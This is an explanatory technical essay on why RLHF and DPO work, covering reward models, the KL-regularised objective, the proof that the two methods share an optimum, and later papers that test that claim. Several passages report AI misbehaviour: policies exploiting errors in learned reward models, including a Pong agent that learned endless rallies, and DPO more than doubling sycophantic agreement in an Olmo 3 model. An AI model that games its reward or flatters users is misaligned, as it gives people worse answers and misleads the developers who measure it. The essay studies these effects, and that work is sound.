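# Why RLHF and DPO work, and whether one objective explains both

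## What do RLHF and DPO do, and what does it mean to say that they work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response someone preferred. RLHF uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or trial and error. It adjusts the probabilities the language model assigns to the two responses, using the kind of loss function that trains a yes-or-no classifier.

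RLHF and DPO look different, but both produce models whose responses people prefer to those of the starting model. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO shows that, under certain assumptions, the two methods have the same optimum. In practice, they often produce different models from the same data, so this result cannot fully explain why they work. The explanation also depends on what "works" means, since researchers have used the word in at least four ways.

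### One labelled pair, followed through both methods

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains in a few sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B, about as long, repeats the common error that the sky reflects the sea. A labeler prefers A, so A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one.

RLHF and DPO normally start from a language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on internet text teaches a model to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).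 One copy of the resulting model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is then trained further. The policy is treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Another copy, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen.

RLHF next needs its reward model r(x, y), which takes a prompt and a whole response and returns one number. The label on our pair contains a choice and no number, so fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

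P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other. Only the difference affects the probability, so adding 10 to every response's score changes no predictions. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention.

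The training loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), the same loss that logistic regression uses. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, it gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Training raises A's score relative to B's. The pair is used only to train the reward model, so the policy never trains on A or B directly. Ouyang and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

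What the policy does train on is the KL-regularised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with each y sampled from the policy π

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, equal to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model multiplied by β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

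Sampling text is a discrete step, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. The early systems for language maximised it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling and updating. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward for each is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, so that pushing the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 brings no further gain. Clipping allows several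 passes over one batch without destructively large updates. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

DPO takes the pair from the same starting point and goes straight to the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define an implicit reward for any response:

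r̂(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write it. The loss is then −log σ(r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)), which is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that, partway through training, the two models give our responses these natural-log probabilities, each a sum over tokens:

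| Response | Reference model | Policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| B (rejected) | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, the implied probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The policy was then about 55 times more likely to write B than A, and it is now nearly three times more likely to write A than B.

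Each update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight of β · σ(−margin), here 0.1 × 0.38. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. But the loss depends only on the margin. If the policy's log-probabilities had been −43 for A and −44 for B, the margin would still have been 0.5, even though A would have become less likely than at the start.

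### Fresh samples and fixed data

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset and the policy generates no responses during training. RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage is online because each round of updates uses responses that the current policy has just generated. Training can be online in this sense without new human labels. Stiennon and colleagues call their feedback collection offline because they sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, but their PPO stage still sampled from the policy.

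Online DPO uses the DPO loss but samples both responses in each pair from the policy being trained. These new pairs need labels during training, which often come from an explicit reward model. An experiment that compares standard RLHF with standard DPO therefore changes both whether there is a separate reward model and where the responses come from.

Another difference is the direction of the KL divergence. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)) is an average under p, so each response is weighted by its probability under the first distribution. If a reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and a policy puts 99% on one of them, the divergence is 0.64 with the policy first and 1.61 with the reference model first. If the policy gives the other response zero probability, the policy-first figure rises only to 0.69, while the reference-first figure becomes infinite.

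The KL penalty in RLHF takes the policy as its first argument, an order that machine-learning researchers call reverse KL. The penalty is small if the policy stops producing half of what the reference model would have written, but large if it produces text that the reference model would almost never write. It is also large for complete collapse, and would be 42β for a policy that always answered with response A, word for word. Forward KL puts the fixed target first and penalises a model for leaving out anything that the target does. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence of this type, with the example responses as the target. PPO's own optional KL penalty is a different quantity from the one in RLHF, because it compares successive policies, with the old policy first. DPO is derived from an objective that contains the policy-first divergence, but its loss never computes a divergence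 and uses the reference model only in the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair.

### Four meanings of "works"

Most claims of success rest on the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's response to that of a comparison model. The win rate depends on the choice of judge and comparison model, and superficial traits such as length can raise it. Stiennon and colleagues found that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their larger human-feedback model and its supervised counterpart.

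A method can also be said to work if it reaches a higher value of the KL-regularised objective, meaning more reward for a given divergence from the reference model. But the reward is usually a learned estimate of what people want, and a policy can raise the estimate by exploiting its errors, so the objective can increase without an increase in the win rate.

Another test is whether a reward model, explicit or implicit, also scores the response that people chose higher in comparisons it never trained on. Ranking responses is a separate ability from writing them. In the second set of DPO numbers above, the policy ranks A and B correctly even though it has become less likely to write A.

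Most people outside the field would say that RLHF or DPO works if the model behaves better in use, which includes answering truthfully, following instructions, and producing less harmful or flattering text. People do not always prefer the response that is better by these standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at every stage of post-training, including DPO, for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the change.

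An explanation of one kind of success may not explain the others. For example, a proof about the optimum of the KL-regularised objective doesn't show whether its reward is higher for truthful responses, or whether training gets close to the optimum.

### The first successes

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, while a reward model and a policy trained side by side. With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. In under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, though nobody had written a reward function for backflips. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of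 training, the policy exploited the parts of the true reward that the reward model had failed to capture. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to text. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in 24 to 48 tokens, using a dataset that grew to 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Because of that correction, this is one of the cleaner early results on win rate, but it covers one narrow task, and the researchers had trained the labelers closely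 to share their own standards.

InstructGPT extended the approach to the prompts customers typed into OpenAI's interface. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that figure combines the effects of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. A comparison with a supervised model of the same size better isolates the effect of RLHF, and there labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

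Ouyang and colleagues also measured the other senses of success, with mixed results. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers inside it. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It also scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, though the researchers removed much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

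Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether DPO could match these results without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both terms of the KL-regularised objective. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This suggests that PPO's weakness in that set-up was in its optimisation rather than its reward model.

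When GPT-4 was the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, so using it as the judge is not an obvious flaw.

The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers tried only one PPO model there, a public one, and could not get it to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO training. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling (drawing 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest) as a stand-in for RLHF. DPO did as well or better. These results showed that a far simpler method could compete at up to 6 billion parameters. They did not settle which method is better, and several later comparisons favoured PPO.

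### How laboratories use the two methods now

DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute and is easy to run. Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, from a textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, recommends that most practitioners start with DPO, and thinks the choice among its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

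Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers usually combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which much of the reward comes from checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Ettinger and colleagues say that the DPO stage improved the model beyond what supervised fine-tuning could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training a small model in a similar order, with a long stage of imitating a stronger model's outputs, a short DPO run, and then reinforcement learning interleaved with more fine-tuning.

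Other training recipes put DPO last. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes five rounds of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) against a reward model, on about 169,000 prompts, followed by one pass of DPO over only about 1,000 pairs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO that drops the value function and compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Mistral also finishes with DPO, in its online form. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), its reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and then online DPO, while its ordinary chat models skip the GRPO stage. In online DPO, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss weights both possible orderings by those probabilities instead of treating one response as the certain winner.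 A response stuck in an endless loop is automatically ranked as the worse one. Mistral found that this improved alignment with human preferences significantly over offline DPO. The recipe combines DPO's loss with RLHF's reward model and fresh samples, so its success is not evidence for either method alone.

The published outlines of some pipelines include no DPO stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the recipes of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as alternating rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes general reinforcement learning with rewards from a mixture of fixed rules and learned reward models. The model's developers added responses by human experts as examples of style, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

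Reward models have changed too, and NVIDIA now uses a generative one, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and have errors that are harder for a policy to exploit. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative reward model compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt. None of these reports covers GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers may use different methods.

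Human labels have become less central. Lambert notes that most popular datasets for DPO-style training are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of others. Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer. An account of DPO that relies on how people choose between responses also has to explain why training on such pairs works.

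## What does the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum establish?

The usual explanation of why DPO works is that it has the same optimal policy as RLHF. A short proof derives the policy that maximises RLHF's objective, then shows that the same policy minimises DPO's loss. The proof is sound, but it applies to a language model only under strong assumptions. Two recent papers go further and argue that the two methods have different optima even in principle.

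### The derivation

Take one prompt x and a reward function r that scores every possible response. RLHF's objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Both parts are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with each y sampled from π

Now build a new distribution. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

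π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π\* is the one policy that maximises the objective.

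Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not easily use it to train a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by using the formula for the reward instead of the one for the policy. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

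P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π\*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π\*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

This expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of the optimal policy π\*, without a reward model or Z(x). DPO replaces the unknown π\* with a trainable policy, and its loss is lowest when that policy makes the recorded choices most probable.

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, such as those that OpenAI's labelers produced for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. Z(x) cancels from the probability of each choice.

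### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, U, V and W, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| V | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| W | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by the same amount, log Z = 1.027, so the differences between responses exactly match the true differences.

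W has the highest reward, but the optimal policy writes it only about half the time. A policy that always wrote W would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61 for its distance from the reference model, for a net of 0.39. The reference model itself scores 0.70, and the optimal policy scores 1.03. With β = 0.1, the penalty would matter much less, and the optimal policy would write W more than 99.9% of the time.

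DPO reaches the same probabilities from the choices alone. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose V over U and W over V 73% of the time each, and W over U 88% of the time. With enough labels, the average loss on a pair is lowest when the sigmoid of the margin equals the frequency of the choice, which here means margins of 1, 1 and 2. To produce those margins, the policy must make V 1.63 times as likely as U (0.3/0.5 × e) and W 2.96 times as likely as U (0.2/0.5 × e²). Since the three probabilities sum to 1, they must be 0.179 for U, 0.292 for V and 0.529 for W. DPO doesn't need to compute Z, because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1.

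The constant shift of 1.027 changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, so Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only by such a shift as equivalent. They prove that each group of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. A reward written as this log-ratio can therefore produce any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences. But the proof allows π to be any probability distribution, and a real network can represent only some of them.

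### What the proof needs

The claim that DPO and RLHF "are equivalent" can mean that both find the optimal policy for people's true reward function, or only that both return the same policy, which may be a poor one. Finding the true optimum requires more:

- People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward function. If most people prefer U to V, V to W and W to U, no set of scores fits their choices.
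- The policy class, meaning all the distributions that the network can represent, must contain π\*. RLHF also needs a reward model that can represent the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.
- The comparisons must cover all responses. They need not include every pair, since comparing U with V and V with W also settles the difference between U and W. But if W appears in no comparison, its reward could be anything.
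- The data must be unlimited. In ten comparisons of U with W, the most likely result is nine wins for W, which implies a reward difference of 2.2 instead of 2. There is also a 28% chance that W wins all ten, in which case no finite margin minimises the loss.
- Optimisation must be exact, so that training reaches the lowest value of each loss and the highest value of RLHF's objective.

Both methods must also use the same reference model and the same β.

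In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that, with exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO both reach the highest possible value of the KL-regularised objective, measured with the true reward. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and that infinitely many labelled pairs come from the reference model. Shi and colleagues treat this result as a baseline and say that its assumptions often fail in practice. One of their examples is InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. There is little reason to expect networks of such different sizes to represent matching sets of functions.

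### Two routes to the same likelihood

The two methods need fewer conditions merely to return the same policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. It starts from maximum likelihood, the standard practice of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. This is the same as minimising a forward KL divergence with the data as the target. If we picture the available models as a surface and the data as a point off it, fitting a model means projecting the point onto the surface.

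DPO projects the comparisons directly onto the set of policies, while RLHF does this in two steps. Fitting the reward model projects the comparisons onto the set of reward functions, and reinforcement learning then projects the result onto the set of policies. The reinforcement learning step is a projection because J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), so maximising the objective means finding the available policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π\*. This makes sense even if the network cannot represent π\* exactly.

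Swamy and colleagues ask what RLHF gains by training a separate reward model first. Their Theorem 2.2 covers a simplified case with no reference model, in which an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the policy's output varied) replaces the KL penalty and β = 1. Without a reference model, a policy's implicit reward for a response is the log-probability of that response, so every policy defines a reward function. If the separate reward model can represent exactly these reward functions and optimisation is exact, RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy.

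Both methods start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward r̂(y) equals log π̂(y), where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(r̂(y)), which equals π̂(y). Since π̂ is already in the policy class, projecting onto that class leaves it unchanged.

The proof does not require unlimited data, full coverage, or people who actually follow the Bradley-Terry model. If W beats U in nine comparisons out of ten, both methods fit a reward difference of 2.2, so they agree even though that answer is wrong. Under these assumptions, sampling fresh responses and scoring them with the reward model uses computing power without improving the result, because the comparisons already contained all the information about people's preferences.

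Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model and requires an extra condition. The best policy for a fitted reward r̂ is now proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)). If exp(r̂) is the distribution of some language model, this is the product of two language models, which a third network of the same design may be unable to represent. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the policy class contains both the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies and the one that minimises the version of the loss without a reference model. RLHF and DPO then return the same policy. The extra condition would be unnecessary if the reward model could represent exactly the functions log(π/π_ref) for policies π in the class, since the best policy for such a reward is π.

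For simplicity, both proofs assume that each loss has a single lowest point, though Swamy and colleagues note that the argument also works for sets of solutions. When the data are incomplete, there can be many solutions. If no comparison includes W, for example, policies that give W very different probabilities have the same lowest DPO loss. Two methods can share the same set of solutions and still produce different policies from it.

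Developers often come close to meeting the assumption about matching classes, because they build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The two sets of functions are then similar but not necessarily the same. Even when Swamy and colleagues matched the architecture, data and starting model, training on fresh samples still beat offline DPO, so at least one assumption of the theorem must fail in practice.

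### Does a poor reference model break the equivalence?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the original derivation hides an assumption. In their view, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. The closed-form optimum shows when this happens:

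log( π\*(chosen) / π\*(rejected) ) = log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) + ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / β

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order. Yang and colleagues state in Theorem 3.5 that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair.

An example shows that the "only if" part is wrong when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two possible responses a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, the reward difference is 1, and β = 1. The right-hand side is then −2.20 + 1 = −1.20, so the condition fails. RLHF's optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9), or about 0.23. People choose that response 73% of the time, so DPO's average loss is lowest at a margin of 1. At that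 margin, the log-ratio is −1.20 and the better response has a probability of about 0.23, the same as at RLHF's optimum.

The table compares four possible policies. It sets the worse response's reward to 0, and the last two columns differ only in the labels.

| Policy's probability of the better response | Margin | RLHF objective | DPO loss, better response wins 73% of labels | DPO loss, better response wins every label |
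|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference model) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.23 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 2.20 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.86 | 1.19 | 0.01 |

RLHF's objective is highest at 0.23, which is also where DPO's loss with Bradley-Terry labels is lowest. Only the last column keeps improving as the better response becomes more likely, and the "only if" half of Yang and colleagues' proof relies on the kind of labels used there, in which the better response always wins. They start at the optimal policy, shift a little probability towards the better response, and show that the loss on those labels falls. Under Bradley-Terry, the worse response wins in the other 27% of labels, and these make the loss rise again once the margin passes 1.

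The step also proves too much, because it never uses the fact that the reference model is poor. With one-sided labels, it would show that DPO overshoots the optimum for a good reference model too. The "if" half of the proof uses Bradley-Terry probabilities rather than one-sided labels, so the two halves describe different data. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

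Their paper does show a real weakness in the optimum that RLHF and DPO share, which is that it can favour the worse response. With either method, the better response in the example would overtake the worse one only if β fell below about 0.46.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often their condition fails. For Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.1, it failed on 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. That average looks too small, since it implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, people would then choose the better response barely more than half the time. But even a reward difference of 1 would add only 10 to the log-ratio, so the condition would probably still fail often.

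A policy can fail in this way and still write good responses most of the time. The log-ratio compares the total probabilities of two specific texts, and longer texts usually have lower total probability because each token multiplies it by a number below 1. A short bad response can therefore be more probable than one particular long good response.

The more practical finding is that DPO did worse than Yang and colleagues' own method when training started from a damaged model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat prompts, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%. DPO had scored 25% from the ordinary model, although with a different judge. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires a larger margin on each pair and scored 28%,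 27% and 24% from the damaged models.

A plausible reason is that DPO's updates put less weight on a pair as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still favours the worse response. In the two-response example, σ(−margin) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 by the time the two responses are equally likely. The experiment suggests that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference model and that a larger margin helps. It does not show that RLHF would recover better, because Yang and colleagues did not run RLHF from the damaged models.

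### Does a fixed dataset move the optimum?

In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) question the shared optimum for a different reason. They define an online loss that uses pairs sampled from the current policy, and prove that the KL-regularised optimum minimises it. They write this loss as the DPO loss plus two terms, one of which disappears only if the current policy matches the distribution that generated the dataset. They conclude that training on a fixed dataset pulls DPO's target away from the optimum.

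That conclusion does not follow, because two losses can have different values and still be lowest at the same point. In the three-response example, the source of the data determines how often each pair appears, and therefore its weight in the average loss. But margins of 1, 1 and 2 minimise the loss on every pair at once. If 98% of the comparisons were between U and V, and each of the other two pairs made up 1%, the best policy would still be 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The mix of pairs matters when the data are limited or when no available policy can produce all the right margins together.

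### The same optimum by different paths

Even when the equivalence holds, it describes only the final solution. Shi and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO can converge to the same solution along different trajectories and at different rates.

To see the difference in the three-response example, suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response and currently almost never writes W. The last two columns give the exact gradient on each logit, which is the direction and strength of the next update. DPO's pairs come from the reference model, and β = 1.

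| Response | Current probability | Optimal probability | RLHF update | DPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.60 | 0.179 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| V | 0.39 | 0.292 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| W | 0.01 | 0.529 | +0.05 | +0.25 |

RLHF mostly raises the probability of V, even though V is already more likely than it will be at the optimum. Its update for each response is proportional to how often the policy currently writes that response, and the policy rarely writes W, so W gets little weight. DPO raises W immediately because W's weight depends on how often it appears in the dataset. If the dataset seldom included W, DPO would also raise it slowly. With enough exact updates, both methods would reach the same probabilities.

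In practice, reinforcement learning also has to estimate its updates from a limited batch of responses. Rafailov and colleagues argue that these estimates can be very noisy unless the algorithm first subtracts something close to β log Z(x) from each reward. Subtracting it doesn't change the optimum, but training can be unstable without it. PPO has to approximate this term with a learned value function, whereas DPO's log-ratio already includes it.

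Such problems may explain why PPO did worse than DPO in their film-review experiment, even with the true reward. No policy can get a higher reward than the closed-form optimum at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum. Developers also stop DPO early on purpose, sometimes after one pass over the data, so the model they release depends on the path training took.

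## Does one family of objectives contain both methods?

RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into rewards. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the probability that people prefer one response to another, and defines a family of objectives called Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, one member of this family has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Another member gives a different method, IPO, which avoids a weakness in that shared optimum.

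### The ΨPO objective

For a given prompt, let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′. The objective is:

maximise E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from the policy π and y′ from μ

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. The first term is large when people tend to prefer the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The second is the same KL penalty as in RLHF. Averaging Ψ over the dataset's responses gives each y a single score that acts as its reward, so the closed-form optimum from the DPO derivation still applies.

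RLHF corresponds to choosing Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds. This function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so under Bradley-Terry Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect the optimum. This gives RLHF's KL-regularised objective, and the policy that maximises it also minimises DPO's loss.

This result assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Without that assumption, DPO and RLHF can still share an optimum, as Azar and colleagues also prove, but the log-odds version of ΨPO can have a different one.

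The log-odds also reward near-certain wins heavily. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

The simplest alternative is the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The first term is then just the policy's win rate against the dataset's responses, and the method is called IPO, for Identity Preference Optimization. A developer could maximise this objective by reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward. Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss that, like DPO's, needs only a fixed set of pairs:

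IPO loss = (margin − 1/2)²

The target is the same for every pair, but conflicting labels pull the margin in opposite directions. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally common in the data, and people choose the better one 73% of the time. With a target of 0.5 for each pair, the average target is 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23, which equals the difference between the two responses' win rates against the dataset.

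IPO's optimum depends on which responses are in the dataset, even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example, U, V and W have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If nearly all the dataset's responses are U, W wins 88% of its comparisons and V wins 73%, so IPO's best margin between them is 0.15. If nearly all are W, W wins 50% and V wins 27%, so the best margin is 0.23. DPO's best margin is 1 in both cases.

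### What happens when every label agrees

If people always choose A over B, only an infinite difference in reward fits under Bradley-Terry. DPO's loss is 0.0067 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10, and it keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best policy never writes B. Raising β does not prevent this, because an infinite difference divided by a larger β is still infinite.

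The table shows the optimal probability of the better response when the reference model gives each of the two responses 50%.

| β | DPO, better response wins 99% of labels | DPO, better response wins every label | IPO, better response wins every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.51 |

When all the labels prefer the same response, β has no effect on DPO's optimum, whereas IPO's optimum stays close to the reference model if β is large. If 1% of the labels prefer the other response, β still controls how far DPO moves the policy.

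Unanimous labels are common even when opinion is divided, because most datasets have few labels for each pair. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all choose A 51% of the time.

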